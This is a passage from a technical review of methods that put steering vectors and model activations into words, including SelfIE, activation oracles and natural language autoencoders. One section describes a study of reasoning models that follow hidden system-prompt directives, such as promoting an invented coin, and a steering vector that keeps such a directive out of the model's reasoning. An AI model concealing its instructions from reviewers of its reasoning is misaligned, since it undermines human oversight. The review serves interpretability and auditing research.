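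- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the first word of its answer. It often dips at scales between 30 and 50, where the explanations tend to be good, and then grows. But its lowest value is usually at smaller scales, sometimes at zero, where the prompt contains nothing of the feature.

Since each fails at a different end of the range, they normalized both and combined them with a weight w:

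composite(scale) = w · self-similarity(scale) − (1 − w) · entropy(scale)

They then generated 32 explanations per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, for half of the features of a Gemma 2B SAE, and dropped features with low self-similarity. Llama 70B compared each feature's three best explanations, ranked by composite score, to its existing label, which GPT-3.5 had written from texts that activate the feature. The explanations agreed with the labels for about 54 percent of features.

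Kharlapenko and colleagues checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. On a lenient reading, the self-explanation alone was right for 33 features and the existing label alone for 9. On a strict reading, the figures were 20 and 21. The readings differ on cases such as a feature active mostly on the word "compile", where the self-explanation gave the word's meaning but not the word itself. The existing labels were also weak, because GPT-3.5 had been given only a few texts per feature. More importantly, an explanation counted as right if it fit the texts on which the feature is active. Nobody added the features to the model to test whether the explanations predicted its output.

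The wording of the question also limits the answer. One feature was active only on words that start with "Char". When asked for its meaning, the model described a gift (from "charity") and something pleasant or charming, and no reader could guess the rule from those descriptions. A prompt that asked the model to repeat X four times worked better for this feature. An unknown steering vector may need both prompts, and perhaps others that ask about style or language. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that lightly fine-tuned explainers significantly outperform these untrained methods.

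### Two readings of a vector for hiding instructions

In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) interpreted the same steering vectors with both vocabulary projection and SelfIE. They also steered with these vectors, so the interpretations can be compared with the vectors' actual effects. They used models that write out their reasoning before answering. A system prompt gave the model a hidden directive, such as always recommending an invented cryptocurrency called StableLedger Coin.

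Difference-of-means vectors for the model MiniMax-M2.5 were made from 40 pairs of system prompts. In each pair, only one prompt told the model to keep the directive out of its reasoning. The vector from harmless directives and the vector from harmful ones had a cosine similarity of 0.80.

Vocabulary projection gave readable tokens from about layer 30 of 62. With a negative multiplier, both vectors pointed to "System" and to Chinese tokens that mean "strictly follow". The SelfIE descriptions changed with the strength α, which is measured here in units of the activation's own length:

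| α | Vector from harmless directives | Vector from harmful directives |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | a system of rules that governs another system of rules | a requirement that users can define data validation rules |
| +0.50 | inner thoughts and how they shape the outside world | "The world is a reflection of your mind", repeated |
| +0.75 | sentences about a member of a minority group, repeated | nearly the same sentences |

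At negative strength, both methods link the vectors to systems and rules, and the steered text fits this. With α = −0.75 at layer 44, the model mentioned its system prompt more often than usual and argued that the instruction to promote the coin was problematic. However, a reader with only the SelfIE description of data validation rules would probably expect a software specification. The tokens "System" and "strictly follow" match the steered text better.

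SelfIE fails at positive strength. Adding the vector makes the model stop mentioning its instructions but keep recommending the coin, which nobody would predict from a sentence about minorities. One likely reason is that the vector's effect is to remove something, while the model is prompted to describe something present. Describing −v and reversing the prediction would have worked better here. That won't always work, because the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues slightly lowered sycophancy with either sign.

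Shi and colleagues take the nearly identical descriptions at +0.75 as a sign that the two vectors share a direction. Their cosine similarity of 0.80 supports that conclusion, but the descriptions add little further evidence. At a high scale, a vector could produce repetitive text just by disturbing the model, whatever its direction, as with the generic explanations that Gemma produced. Testing a random vector of the same length in the same prompt would have settled whether the direction mattered, but the paper reports no such test for SelfIE.

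It does report measurements of the steering effect, which show what an accurate label would have been. In 480 answers from MiniMax-M2.5, a keyword detector found references to instructions in 43.8 percent of reasoning texts at α = −0.5, 37.5 percent without steering and 21.9 percent at α = +0.5. A second language model, which looked for subtler signs of a hidden directive, still flagged 92 to 94 percent of the texts with harmful directives at every strength. A good label would therefore be "avoids words that refer to its instructions" rather than "hides its directive".

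The researchers also steered another model, Qwen3-14B, with random vectors. At α = +1, a random vector raised the share of texts with such references from 7.5 to 12.5 percent, while the hiding vector lowered it to 6.5 percent. The difference between the two vectors is significant, but the hiding vector's one-point drop is not. At α = −1.5, the hiding vector raised the share to 18.8 percent, and a random vector of equal length raised it to 17.5 percent. So in Qwen, "mentions its instructions more often" is a correct prediction for −v, but it barely distinguishes −v from a random vector.

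### Asking whether the model detects a vector

Lindsey (2025) used a related design in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The prompt told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The vector was the difference between activations on two contrasting texts, and Lindsey added it to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer. With a vector made from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

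Three later studies used more concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts in two large open models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) tested 500 in Gemma 3 27B. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models to report and name vectors, then tested them on 121 new concepts. A false alarm is a report of a thought when there was no vector.

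| Model | Reports a thought | Names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Lindsey) | not separated | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 39.5% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B after training (Rivera and Africa) | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |

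The naming rates are not directly comparable. Most require the model to report a thought first. Macar and colleagues instead wrote the beginning of Gemma's answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about") and let the model complete it, so its naming rate can exceed its detection rate. This version is the closest to an explanation prompt. Both Gemma figures come from 100 of the 500 concepts. The figures for Qwen3-235B and Llama are from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent answers.

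The false-alarm rates of zero matter because a "yes" is informative only if the model says it less often without a vector. The base version of Gemma, which was not trained as an assistant, reported a thought in 42.3 percent of trials without a vector and in about 40 percent of trials with one. Even a model that never raises a false alarm may say yes only because the vector has disturbed its processing. When Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen3-235B at layer 30, it also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. In the settings they consider sound, it reported its own injected thoughts more often than it said yes to any of these other questions, so disturbance explains some of the reports but not all.

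Someone who wants a label already knows that a vector is present and needs only its name. Several results suggest that models detect a vector and name it in different ways. In Gemma, detection peaked when the vector was added at the middle layers, while naming improved toward the late layers, where the vector has a short path to the output. Macar and colleagues also found a group of internal features that favor answering "no" when the model is asked whether it detects a vector. When they undid the vector's effect on these features, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent, while the naming rate fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent.

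Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the injected concept's content would make mistakes related to that concept, whereas these models fall back on common, concrete, pleasant words. They think the models detect that something is unusual but name the right concept only when steering makes them say it.

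In their most direct test, they added the vector only while the model processed the prompt, not while it wrote the answer. Qwen3-235B then gave far fewer correct names, which is good evidence that steering had produced most of the earlier ones.

### When the label is an effect of the vector

In Lindsey's simple example of the problem, a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true, but the model had not recognized the concept before it wrote the word.

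This can be harmless when the goal is to predict effects. A vector that makes the model write "ocean" in an explanation prompt may well make it write about the ocean elsewhere. The explanation prompt is then a small steering experiment, and its result is direct evidence of what the vector does on at least one prompt. This is an advantage over a label that describes when a direction is active.

A single explanation prompt can give a misleading label. The vector in the earlier example makes the model produce the opposite of whatever word it receives, so the word it produces depends on the prompt. If the explanation prompt leaves the model about to write "hot", adding the vector produces "cold". A reader would then label the vector "cold" and be wrong on every prompt where the model was about to write "cold". Running several explanation prompts would expose the problem, because the answers would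 contradict each other.

A vector's effect can also appear in how the model answers rather than in the meaning it gives for the word X. A vector that makes the model refuse might make it decline to explain X, and one that makes it write in French might produce a French definition of something irrelevant. An automatic procedure that copies the definition into a label would miss these effects.

The explanation prompt also differs from steering in where the vector acts. SelfIE inserts the vector only at the placeholders, and it can affect the model's later words through attention. In ordinary steering, the experimenter often adds the vector to every token of the answer. A vector that has a strong effect in steering may therefore have a weak effect in the explanation prompt, and the description may then come mostly from the prompt's wording.

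Several controls help to separate these sources:

- **No vector.** Chen and colleagues' relevancy score makes this comparison for every word. It identifies words that the prompt would have produced anyway.
- **Random vectors of the same length.** If "apple" or a sentence about minorities also appears with random vectors, it is a product of the disturbance and should not go into the label.
- **Reversed sign.** If v and −v receive the same description, it probably does not depend on the direction. Macar and colleagues subtracted pairs of readily detected concept vectors from each other in both orders. In 23.3 percent of the pairs, both orders led Gemma to report a thought, so the report alone does not reveal the direction.
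- **Misleading text.** Rivera and Africa injected one concept while the prompt asked about another, and a trained Gemma 2 9B still named the injected concept 89 percent of the time. When earlier text in the prompt dwelt on the other concept, this fell to 70 percent. An explanation prompt should therefore contain no hints about what the vector might be.

None of these controls can distinguish a report from a steering effect. A random vector does not steer the model toward "ocean" either, so passing the test shows only that "ocean" comes from the vector. Removing the vector before the model answers is a better test of whether the model is reporting something, but a person who wants to predict behavior doesn't need to know whether it is.

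Tests with random vectors can also make a trained model look more reliable than it is. The trained Gemma correctly reported no concept for 94 percent of them, but its training had included random vectors as examples to reject. It also missed many real steering vectors, reporting only 1 percent of those that Rivera and Africa made with principal component analysis and scaled to the same length. Xenos and colleagues had found that such vectors steer emotions in Gemma-2-9B almost as well as differences of means, so a missing report does not mean that a vector has no effect.

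Training also changes the explainer in other ways. The same Gemma's score on a grade-school math test fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, and vectors meant to induce wrong answers to factual questions succeeded 39.6 percent of the time, up from 14.1 percent before training. A vector's effect on the trained copy may therefore differ from its effect on the original model.

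## Models trained to describe activations

A model not trained for the task has to interpret an inserted vector with skills it learned for reading words. Several groups have therefore trained copies of a model, called activation verbalizers, to take vectors as input and describe them in sentences. This training can damage a model's other abilities, as it did in Rivera and Africa's experiments, but that matters less if the copy only writes descriptions and researchers steer the original model. A bigger concern is that researchers have mostly trained and tested verbalizers on activations recorded on real text. Results for differences between activations are fewer and weaker.

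### Questions and answers about activations

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training data are synthetic conversations in which a system prompt gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers record activations from a conversation, insert them into a copy of the model, and fine-tune the copy to correctly answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

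Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts, from the LatentQA data
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a movie review is positive
- 600,000 tasks of predicting the words before or after the recorded activations

Any text supplies the answers for the last kind, so it needs no labelling. The resulting model, an activation oracle, receives a prompt with the number of the layer the vectors came from, one placeholder for each vector, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the vector v to the activation h at its placeholder:

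h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

They add the vector because replacing the activation, as LatentQA does, made activations at the placeholders grow up to 100,000-fold during training.

Dividing by ‖v‖ discards the vector's length. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle receives h + (6, 8). It receives the same input for 0.1v and 20v, so its answer cannot depend on the steering strength. Only a change of sign matters, because −v gives h − (6, 8). If a vector makes a model flatter its user at α = 1 and write nonsense at α = 10, the oracle will describe it the same way at both strengths. It will also describe a vector too short to have any effect, probably with confidence. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and did not learn to express uncertainty.

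Most of the tests use ordinary activations. In one test, other researchers had fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals.

### What fine-tuning changed

The test closest to steering vectors uses differences between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, producing six fine-tuned models. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first ten tokens. The result resembles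 a difference-of-means vector, except that the activations come from two models instead of two sets of texts.

The oracle received these differences with the usual scaling and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" A GPT-5 agent read ten of its answers and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. Another language model graded the guess from 1 to 5:

- 1: no valid information
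- 2: roughly the right topic
- 3: the right topic with a hint that something is off, or a statement that the model is misaligned
- 4: the right topic and a statement that something is off and unsafe
- 5: the right topic and a clear warning that the training is unsafe and may misalign the model

The average grade was about 2, similar to that of the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method by Minder and colleagues. That method combines an explanation prompt with text that the model writes while steered with the difference. Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 is close to the highest achievable grade, because five of the six models hardly misbehaved outside the topic of their fine-tuning. But a description can earn a 3 by giving only the topic and a hint that something is wrong with it, and that would fairly describe a model that gives risky financial advice. The oracle's descriptions evidently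 conveyed the vectors' topics but not the harmful part.

This grade measures how well a label describes the vector's source. The label "financial advice" is correct if the fine-tuning data contained financial advice, even if adding the difference to the original model's activations does not make it write financial advice. The researchers did not compare the oracle's descriptions with steered text.

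SAE features are another kind of vector that does not come from a particular text. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on yes-or-no questions about 45,000 of them. The questions were based on labels that GPT-5 mini wrote from the texts where each feature is active. The oracle became much better at describing features, but it did not surpass GPT-5 mini, and its results on the auditing tests hardly improved. They therefore left the features out of the final training data, so the final oracles learned from neither differences nor SAE features.

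### Descriptions that rebuild the vector

About two-fifths of an oracle's training examples are questions that someone has to supply answers for. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, replace these questions with a test that needs no supplied answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a vector z and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ẑ, and the reward increases as ẑ gets closer to z.

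Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the exact reward. A function N rescales both vectors to length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and

reward = −‖N(z) − N(ẑ)‖² / d = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

The second step follows because each rescaled vector has squared length d and their dot product is d times the cosine. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles and −4 for the opposite vector. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that get higher rewards, while the reconstructor is trained directly on the reconstruction error. Like the oracle's formula, this reward does not depend on the vectors' original lengths.

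The reward does not require the descriptions to be readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) trace their readability to the summaries used before reinforcement learning and to a penalty applied during it. Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation, and the penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The verbalizer therefore starts out describing what a text is about, which for a steering vector would mean labeling its source. The autoencoders for three Claude models recovered about 60 to 80 percent of the variation among activations.

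### Adding and subtracting words

A steering vector made by subtraction has a meaning only in relation to both sides, so its description should reflect what the experimenter added and what they took away. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this on four published autoencoders, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". They recorded an activation for each word, computed

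h(woman) + h(king) − h(man)

and checked whether the description of the result mentioned "queen". Their 30,176 combinations cover family terms, capitals, currencies, plurals, past tenses and other relations. These are the results for activations taken at the word itself, with the range across the four models:

| Word in the analogy | Share of descriptions that mention it |
|---|---|
| Target ("queen") | 80–87% |
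| Third word ("king") | 45–78% |
| Second word ("woman") | 27–34% |
| Subtracted word ("man") | almost none |

The verbalizers did more than name a word associated with "king". Among descriptions that mentioned neither "woman" nor "king", 91 to 95 percent named the target. A description of the third word alone might mention the target, as a description of "Baghdad" might mention "Iraq". When such descriptions never did, descriptions of the combined vector still mentioned the target 77 to 82 percent of the time. The result depended on where the researchers recorded the activations. A few positions later, at the token that names the assistant's role, no model's descriptions mentioned the target more than 1.5 percent of the time.

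For difference-of-means vectors, the analogies are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that every activation is the sum of a component c, which all activations share, and a part m that depends on the word. The combined vector is then

c + m(woman) + m(king) − m(man)

The sum adds the component c twice and subtracts it once, so one copy remains. If the analogy holds, the result is close to an ordinary activation for "queen", the kind of input the verbalizer learned to describe. A difference-of-means vector, m(positive) − m(negative), contains no c, which is also why SAE encoders fail on such vectors.

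Blasi Núñez and colleagues first predicted that the differences h(man) − h(woman) and h(king) − h(queen) should receive similar descriptions, then rearranged this prediction into the three-word version before testing it. The two versions are equivalent as statements about vectors, but a verbalizer is not a linear function, so success on one does not guarantee success on the other.

A description of "queen" has no reason to mention "man", so leaving it out is correct in the analogy. But a steering vector made by subtracting calm from anger may work partly by reducing calm, and a label that mentions only anger would then omit part of the effect. Describing −v as well might recover the missing part, though the analogies do not test this.

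### Secret words in the difference between two models

The same researchers also described actual differences between the activations of fine-tuned models and their originals. For each of the four models, they used 20 fine-tuned copies, each of which hints at a different secret word without revealing it. They ran each copy and its original on 20 neutral prompts, subtracted the activations at every token, and generated four descriptions of each difference. They counted a difference as a success if any of its four descriptions named the secret word.

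The verbalizers recovered most of the words from at least one position, but success varied greatly between positions. The best positions were in the system prompt and the chat-formatting markers before the user's prompt. Because the model processes these positions before the prompt, the difference there is the same for all 20 prompts, and a word tends to appear almost always or almost never. Positions inside the user's prompt had lower but more even success rates, mostly below 30 percent. Some successes were accidental. The word "book" appeared for 40 percent of the differences from the copies of Qwen2.5-7B that hid a different word.

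The descriptions seldom covered both parts of what the copies had learned. At positions where they often named the secret word, they rarely mentioned secrets or hints, and vice versa, except in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the dominant concept crowds out the other because the descriptions are short. This omission is serious for steering, because a reader given only the label "moon" cannot tell whether adding the difference would make a model say "moon", hint at it or avoid it.

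Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The researchers kept the original reward and added a bonus for descriptions that contained the secret word or, for analogies, the target. On seven secret words that they had not used in training or in choosing settings, the share of differences whose description named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent in Qwen and from 5.9 to 10.0 percent in Gemma. Words about secrets and hints became less frequent in Qwen's descriptions, as expected, since the bonus rewards only the word itself.

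They also repeated the test on harmful advice, using three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B and the same 1-to-5 scale. The last column shows the grades for an agent that could send up to five prompts to the two models but could not see activations. Each grade is an average over five runs.

| Fine-tuning topic | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Prompts only |
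|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The oracle's score of 4.73 shows that a description of a difference can convey both the topic and that something is wrong. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance only in passing. The agent that read them took the recurring genre for the main finding.

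The Activation Difference Lens did best on average, and it is the only method in the table that shows the agent text generated while steering with the activation difference. This suggests that seeing a vector's effects is more informative than asking a trained model to describe the vector. However, the method also uses an explanation prompt and vocabulary projection, so the comparison cannot isolate the contribution of steering.

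### Training on dictionary directions

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers on vectors that no text produces directly. They take an SAE feature's direction v and add it to the activations over part of a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α n̄ v/‖v‖

Here n̄ is the average length of those activations and α sets the relative strength of the injection. The vector's length again has no effect. The direction is injected at the layer where the SAE was trained, and only the layers after it are fine-tuned. A vector made for layer 16 therefore enters at layer 16, which avoids the mismatch caused by injecting it into an explanation prompt at layer 2.

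The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature labels, and describe the texts on which each feature is most active. A language model filtered out vague or poorly supported labels. Another language model judged whether the verbalizer's explanation of each feature not seen in training agreed with the existing label. The table shows how often they agreed for features that passed a stricter filter, after the verbalizer was trained on 12,000 labels.

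| Model | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.6% (layer 7) | 4.2% (layer 22) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.2% (layer 9) | 10.0% (layer 29) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% (layer 16) | 20.2% (layer 53) |

Training the largest model on 48,000 labels raised agreement at layer 16 to 56.1 percent. At that layer, agreement was 80.5 percent for the features that the SAE's own training had favored. Agreement probably falls at later layers because fewer layers remain to turn the direction into a sentence. If so, the method is least useful for vectors that an experimenter adds at later layers.

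Meng and colleagues also injected several directions together and found that the explanation combined their meanings. When they reversed a direction, the meaning of its explanation shifted correspondingly. Steering vectors usually mix many features with positive and negative coefficients, so a verbalizer that handles sums and reversed signs could also describe the negative part, which an SAE encoder leaves out.

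However, the existing labels cannot show whether the description of a reversed direction is correct. A feature's coefficient is never negative, so no text activates the reversed feature, and Neuronpedia has no label for it. To check the description, someone would have to subtract the feature from the model's activations and read what the model writes. Even for ordinary directions, Meng and colleagues caution that agreement with a label does not prove an explanation correct, because the labels are inferred from examples.

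### Identifying a vector without explaining it

An autoencoder's description only has to let the reconstructor recover the right vector. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can do this without saying anything true about what the vector does. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to recover the vector, whether the second part is true doesn't affect the description's score.

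For steering vectors, the reward can even be higher for the wrong label. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the vector v′ = (1, 0, 5) makes the model write French, and its large third coordinate has no effect. Suppose the reconstructor turns the description "French" into (1, 0, 0) and "numerals" into (0, 0, 1). Their cosines with v′ are about 0.20 and 0.98, so "French" gets a reward of −1.61 and "numerals" gets −0.04. Training would teach the verbalizer to write "numerals" because its reconstruction is close to the vector's direction, even though it predicts the vector's effect badly.

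Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much individual claims contribute to reconstruction by deleting them from descriptions. Deleting true claims about the input text increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, so truth helps. But deleting false claims on a related subject increased the error more than deleting unrelated false claims, so a false claim can be useful if it is close to the subject. Šekrst and Geld add that the rate of invented details did not fall during training, though it should have if the reward punished them effectively. The deletion experiment covered only claims about the text, so it did not test claims about what an activation does.

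Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well a reconstructor can distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the test selected the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation. This method selected the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations, but in only 60.2 percent of comparisons with fluent alternatives that differed from it in one false claim (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50 percent). Paraphrasing the description with an outside model barely changed the reconstructed vector, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor do not seem to rely on a private code.

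The result on single claims comes from one autoencoder and 35 cases. Denamganaï also treated the verbalizer's own description as the true one. If a replaced claim was already made up, neither version should have scored better, which would pull the result toward 50 percent. However, the test compared the reconstructor's output with the real activation, which a person reading the description would not have.

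Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found more direct evidence that more accurate reconstruction does not always come with more useful descriptions. They tested autoencoders for Qwen3-8B on several tasks during training. In one task, the description had to mention a plausible technique the model could have used to solve a math problem. Results on this task improved early and then declined, even as the reconstruction reward kept rising. They also cite an experiment in which several methods of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior.

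Other results are evidence that the descriptions do more than recover the input text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the ordinary activations of three copies of a model, each hiding a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The copies read identical prompts that contained none of these words. At positions where all three had the same text, descriptions named a copy's own word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 percent, so they must contain information from the activations. Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that Qwen3-8B could usually guess a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. These experiments show that descriptions identify what an activation contains, but they do not address Šekrst and Geld's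 objection, which concerns what the activation does.

Rewarding true claims may make a verbalizer worse at describing steering vectors. Bazzani and Mossing continued training for 50 steps, using a language model to check claims against the text and rewarding those it could confirm while penalizing those it could refute. The descriptions became more accurate but mentioned concepts injected by steering less often. One possible reason is that an injected concept does not appear in the text, so the verbalizer had learned to avoid the kind of claim that would describe it.

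### From descriptions to steered text

The objection is easier to answer for steering vectors than for a model's hidden intentions. Šekrst and Geld want explanations to face a test that they would fail if they were false, and anyone with access to the model can run that test for a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse, starting from words. A description of Claude's activations at the end of a line of verse indicated that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

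*VERS* (2026) uses the same idea to steer reasoning models. An autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B describes activations from one piece of reasoning, and the researchers edit the descriptions. The reconstructor converts the original and edited texts into vectors, which the researchers use to make a steering direction. They add this direction at paragraph boundaries while the model writes. Success would show that the reconstructor can turn words into an effective vector, but not that the verbalizer can accurately describe a vector made in another way.

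The closest test in that direction also comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They made difference-of-means vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages, and added them at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model processed 48 documents. The autoencoder then described the steered activations, and a language model judged whether the description mentioned the concept. The autoencoder was trained on activations from layer 24, but it named the concept more reliably when it was given activations from layer 12 or 18.

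Here the verbalizer receives the steered activation h + αv, or a later-layer activation computed from it, rather than the steering vector alone. The advantages are that the shared component c is present, because h contains it, and that the description can depend on steering strength. If h is (10, 0) and v is (0, 1), steering at α = 1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees, while α = 10 turns it by 45 degrees. Rescaling the sum to a fixed length preserves this difference. The disadvantage is that the description also covers the document, so one needs a description of the unsteered activation to tell which parts come from the vector.

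Bazzani and Mossing compared the descriptions with the names of the concepts, as Rivera and Africa did with the models they trained to name injected vectors. They also had evidence about the steered text, and dropped one concept, xylophones, because its vector did not make Qwen talk about them. But they did not check whether anything else in the descriptions matched what the steered model wrote. If a description of the "ocean" vector also mentions sad poetry, only the steered text can show whether the vector has that side effect or the description is wrong. No published study appears to make this comparison for a trained verbalizer.

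## Experiments that compare labels with steered text

Researchers have compared labels with steered text for neurons and SAE features, but rarely for steering vectors. The experimenter starts with a label, intervenes on the model, and has a judge, usually another language model, check the output against the label. The score depends on the quality of the label, but also on the information given to the judge and the alternatives it can choose from.

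### Neurons and the first interventional tests

Neurons are the individual units inside a model's perceptrons. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL from texts that activate them, and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation, on new sentences. The neurons were active on only 64 percent of the words and phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations missed half of the words and phrases that activated the neurons. The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten texts per neuron. If a neuron is active on "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001", the ten texts will rarely include "2001", which would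 reveal the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels describe what neurons contribute to a model's answers. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is", and an experimenter replaces one neuron's value with its value in "The year after 2000 is". If the label "years" describes what the neuron contributes to the answer, the model should now write "2001". They ran tasks of this kind on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, swapping the values of larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those that had the best-scoring explanations for the concept. On most tasks, this changed the answers as intended about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Only the neurons with explanations about numbers did better.

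The weak effects of individual neurons cannot fully explain this failure. Changing a single neuron was not enough in any task tested, but swapping neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept worked far better than swapping neurons chosen by explanation or at random. Some groups of neurons did carry the concept, but the explanations failed to identify them.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) brought the test closer to steering by adding SAE features to the model. For each feature, the researchers sampled 40 passages in which it is active and cut each one off at the first token that activates it. They gave ten passages to the explainer and used the other 30 for scoring. From the last token of the passage onward, they added the feature at a strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a chosen amount, measured as KL divergence,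 which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Labels that described a feature's inputs well did not score better when judged by its effects, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports a weak negative correlation between the two.

### Rating, matching and predicting

In a rating test, the judge reads a label and a steered text and scores how well they fit. The instructions can easily bias the judge. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), the instructions name the steering direction and identify the responses from before and after steering. The judge then rates from 1 to 100 how strongly the steered response corresponds to the direction. Given this information, the judge may find the change where a reader without it would not. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) also names the target, but tells the judge not to reward a text merely for mentioning the target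 word once.

The judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) is given the target concept but has more freedom to reject it, because it can classify an answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted. Its classifications were 94 percent accurate against human ones, which is good evidence that it applies the instructions as a person would. This does not rule out the possibility that naming the target influenced the judge's classifications, because the human annotator followed the same instructions and also knew the target.

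Asking about opposite attributes guards against a judge that simply picks whichever output looks odd. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) gives the judge a steered and an unsteered output and asks which one represents more of an attribute, chosen at random from a pair of opposites. A judge that picks the odd-looking output will be right when the question names the attribute that the vector promotes and wrong when it names the opposite, so it will score about 50 percent.

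In a matching test, a judge picks the text that fits a label, or the label that fits a text, from a set that includes decoys. The chance level is known, but how precise a label must be to pass depends on the decoys. If the steered text is about medicine and the decoys are about football and software, the label "science" is enough to identify it. Vague labels are common. More than 30 percent of the neuron explanations that Huang and colleagues examined contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Decoys from similar vectors, or from the same vector with its sign reversed, require a more precise label.

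Decoys should also be as damaged as the text under test, or the judge may recognize it by its poor quality. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found that random directions can make a model's vocabulary a third less varied when they distort its activations as much as the feature directions do. Damage can also escape the usual automatic checks for repetition and unusual length, which did not flag some steered text whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

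In a prediction test, the procedure described earlier for measuring label accuracy, a reader sees the label but not the steered answer and predicts how steering will change it. The test is harder to pass than a matching test because the label has to imply the right change on each prompt. Suppose three of 12 steered answers are clearly about the ocean. In a matching test, a judge that sees all 12 together can easily match them to the label "ocean", but a reader who predicts the ocean on every prompt will be right only three times. No published experiment appears to have run a prediction test on steering vectors.

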